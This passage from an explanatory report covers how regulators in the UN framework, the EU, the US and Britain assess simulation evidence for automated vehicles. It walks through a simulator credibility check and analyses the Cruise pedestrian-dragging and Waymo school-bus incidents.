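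Simulation is one of three sources of test evidence, along with test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the requirements for this evidence. The assessor must verify that the three sources together cover enough situations to support the safety case. The manufacturer must explain how it selected the scenarios, how it measures coverage and what target it set. The evidence must give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the limits of the operational design domain.

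Much depends on what counts as "reasonable". Suppose a manufacturer divides driving into three speed ranges, three kinds of weather, and day and night. One successful test of each of the 18 combinations gives 100% coverage. But a vehicle that fails 15% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 18. Coverage doesn't measure how reliably the vehicle handles each situation, so the assessor also needs the number of runs and failures in each combination.

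Tests on real roads remain one of the three sources of evidence under the regulation. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, writes that miles driven are not evidence under it, but that claim does not appear in any of the paragraphs it quotes.

Authorities may use simulation themselves. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the regulation's confirmatory tests, which an assessor runs to check the manufacturer's claims. The explanation would allow virtual tests within the simulator's capabilities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Such a test can reveal an error in the manufacturer's report, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test will repeat any error in that simulator.

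Guidance on how to apply the rules was still a draft in the spring of 2026, with a revised version planned for submission in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). Authorities could therefore start with quite different ideas of what counts as a credible simulator.

### Europe, the United States and Britain

The European Union already has binding rules for vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and authorities assess their results, including those from simulation, against set criteria. A risk is *unreasonable* if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition doesn't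 specify how good the human driver is, so a system could meet the standard by matching the average of all drivers, including tired and drunk ones, and still do worse than Waymo's attentive reference driver.

Under an EU scheme for small series, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, for which it adds detailed requirements. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. In the tests, testers must place the smallest road user the system is designed to detect in positions such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop.

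The car must also avoid *all* collisions with people or objects that are in its path, cross it or cut in. A manufacturer that used a probabilistic shield like Cano Córdoba's would accept a small chance of breaking this rule. In practice, the approval authority sets the pass criteria.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying to an authority for approval. The country belongs to the 1998 agreement, so the Global Technical Regulation is the relevant text. In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requested public comments on the draft, including on any conflicts with American safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin the process of adding some or all of the regulation to its own rules. A member that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing.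 The United States backed the new framework in June, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, but that vote alone does not oblige American manufacturers to submit simulation results.

Britain also backed the framework. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a clearer standard than the EU's. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations.

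The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only through that country's own law, so Elliot London overstates its force when he writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that simulation is now mandatory. London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, was also writing before the June vote, when the regulation was still a draft. His account of the draft's requirements is more useful, because it shows what manufacturers will have to document.

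### A credibility assessment, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its car can stop for a stationary vehicle on a dry road at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h), even if the car ahead hides the obstacle until it changes lanes. The manufacturer has tested this mostly in simulation. An assessment would examine five things:

1. **Scope.** The manufacturer states what the simulator is for and where its results stop being valid. Here, they do not cover wet roads. If the simulator gives the software exact positions, they do not cover its cameras either. A change to the Global Technical Regulation proposed in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.
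2. **Input data.** The manufacturer shows where the numbers in the model come from. If engineers measured the brakes with only a driver on board, the simulated stopping distance may be too short for a full car.
3. **Validation against physical tests.** The manufacturer repeats some of the simulated runs on a track and compares the smallest gap to the obstacle, since the claim depends on it. According to London, manufacturers must explain any discrepancies. They should fix the permitted error in advance and set aside some track runs that they have not used to adjust the model.
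4. **Uncertainty.** With braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 52 m to stop. If the true value could be as low as 5.5 m/s², it may need 57 m. A simulation in which the car stops 3 m short of the obstacle therefore does not show that the real car would stop in time.
5. **Change control.** The manufacturer records which version of the software, the car and the simulator produced each result. If a new camera adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2.5 m before it brakes, so the earlier runs no longer support the claim.

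The third step cannot cover every situation; if it could, the simulation would be unnecessary. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that United Nations guidelines therefore call for manufacturers to justify using a simulator beyond the scenarios in which they validated it. In the example, track tests at 15 and 20 m/s would only weakly support a claim about 25 m/s if the brakes lose force as they heat up.

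Similar principles already apply to simpler systems. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. It permits idealised perception in virtual tests, which is reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers but would miss sensor failures like those of Lambertenghi and colleagues' modular system.

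*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general, qualitative and more suited to certification than to scientific rigour. It also criticises them, along with four other frameworks, for assessing models one at a time. A camera model and a brake model may each be accurate, but the simulated car will still stop earlier than the real one would if the simulator passes images to the software without the real computer's delay. The only convincing check is to compare the whole simulated car with the whole real one, as Urtasun proposes.

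London thinks the United Nations rules set no accuracy threshold because a simulation's accuracy depends heavily on how the user configures it. He adds that the required quality is proportionate to the risk. This flexibility is sensible because tests of lane markings and emergency braking need different kinds of accuracy. It also means the manufacturer proposes the standard for judging its own simulator, so the authority needs enough expertise to reject a weak standard.

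### Two failures on the road

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to move the car out of traffic.

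Another driver created the situation that led to the first impact. The Cruise car responded wrongly afterwards, breaking the constraint that a car must not move while a person may be underneath it. Pulling over normally reduces danger, but it was dangerous here because the software's assessment of what had happened was wrong.

Many of the simulation studies described earlier could not detect this kind of failure. The package by Kusari and colleagues, for example, stops the run when the ego vehicle hits something, so a car that stays where it is after a collision would get the same result as one that drives on. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to continue the run after contact, model a person under the car and count any further movement as a separate violation. The accident does not show whether Cruise had simulated such a case, or whether its simulator was inaccurate.

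In the second example, from September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. There was no collision, but NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar cases, some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

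Here the cars broke a traffic law that requires drivers to stop and wait. To obey it, the software has to recognise the bus and its signals, then keep the car stationary until the signals end. The software lacked the rule, or at least did not apply it correctly. The violations continued after an update, so the update had not solved the problem, but we cannot tell from them what Waymo had tested in simulation beforehand.

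A collision count would have recorded these violations only if a child had been hit. The CARLA coefficients and NAVSIM subscores described earlier do not cover school buses either. School buses stop on American streets every school day, so a developer does not need a simulator that can generate rare events to test for this fault. But even a perfectly realistic simulation of a stopped school bus would expose the fault only if the test counted driving past the bus as a violation.
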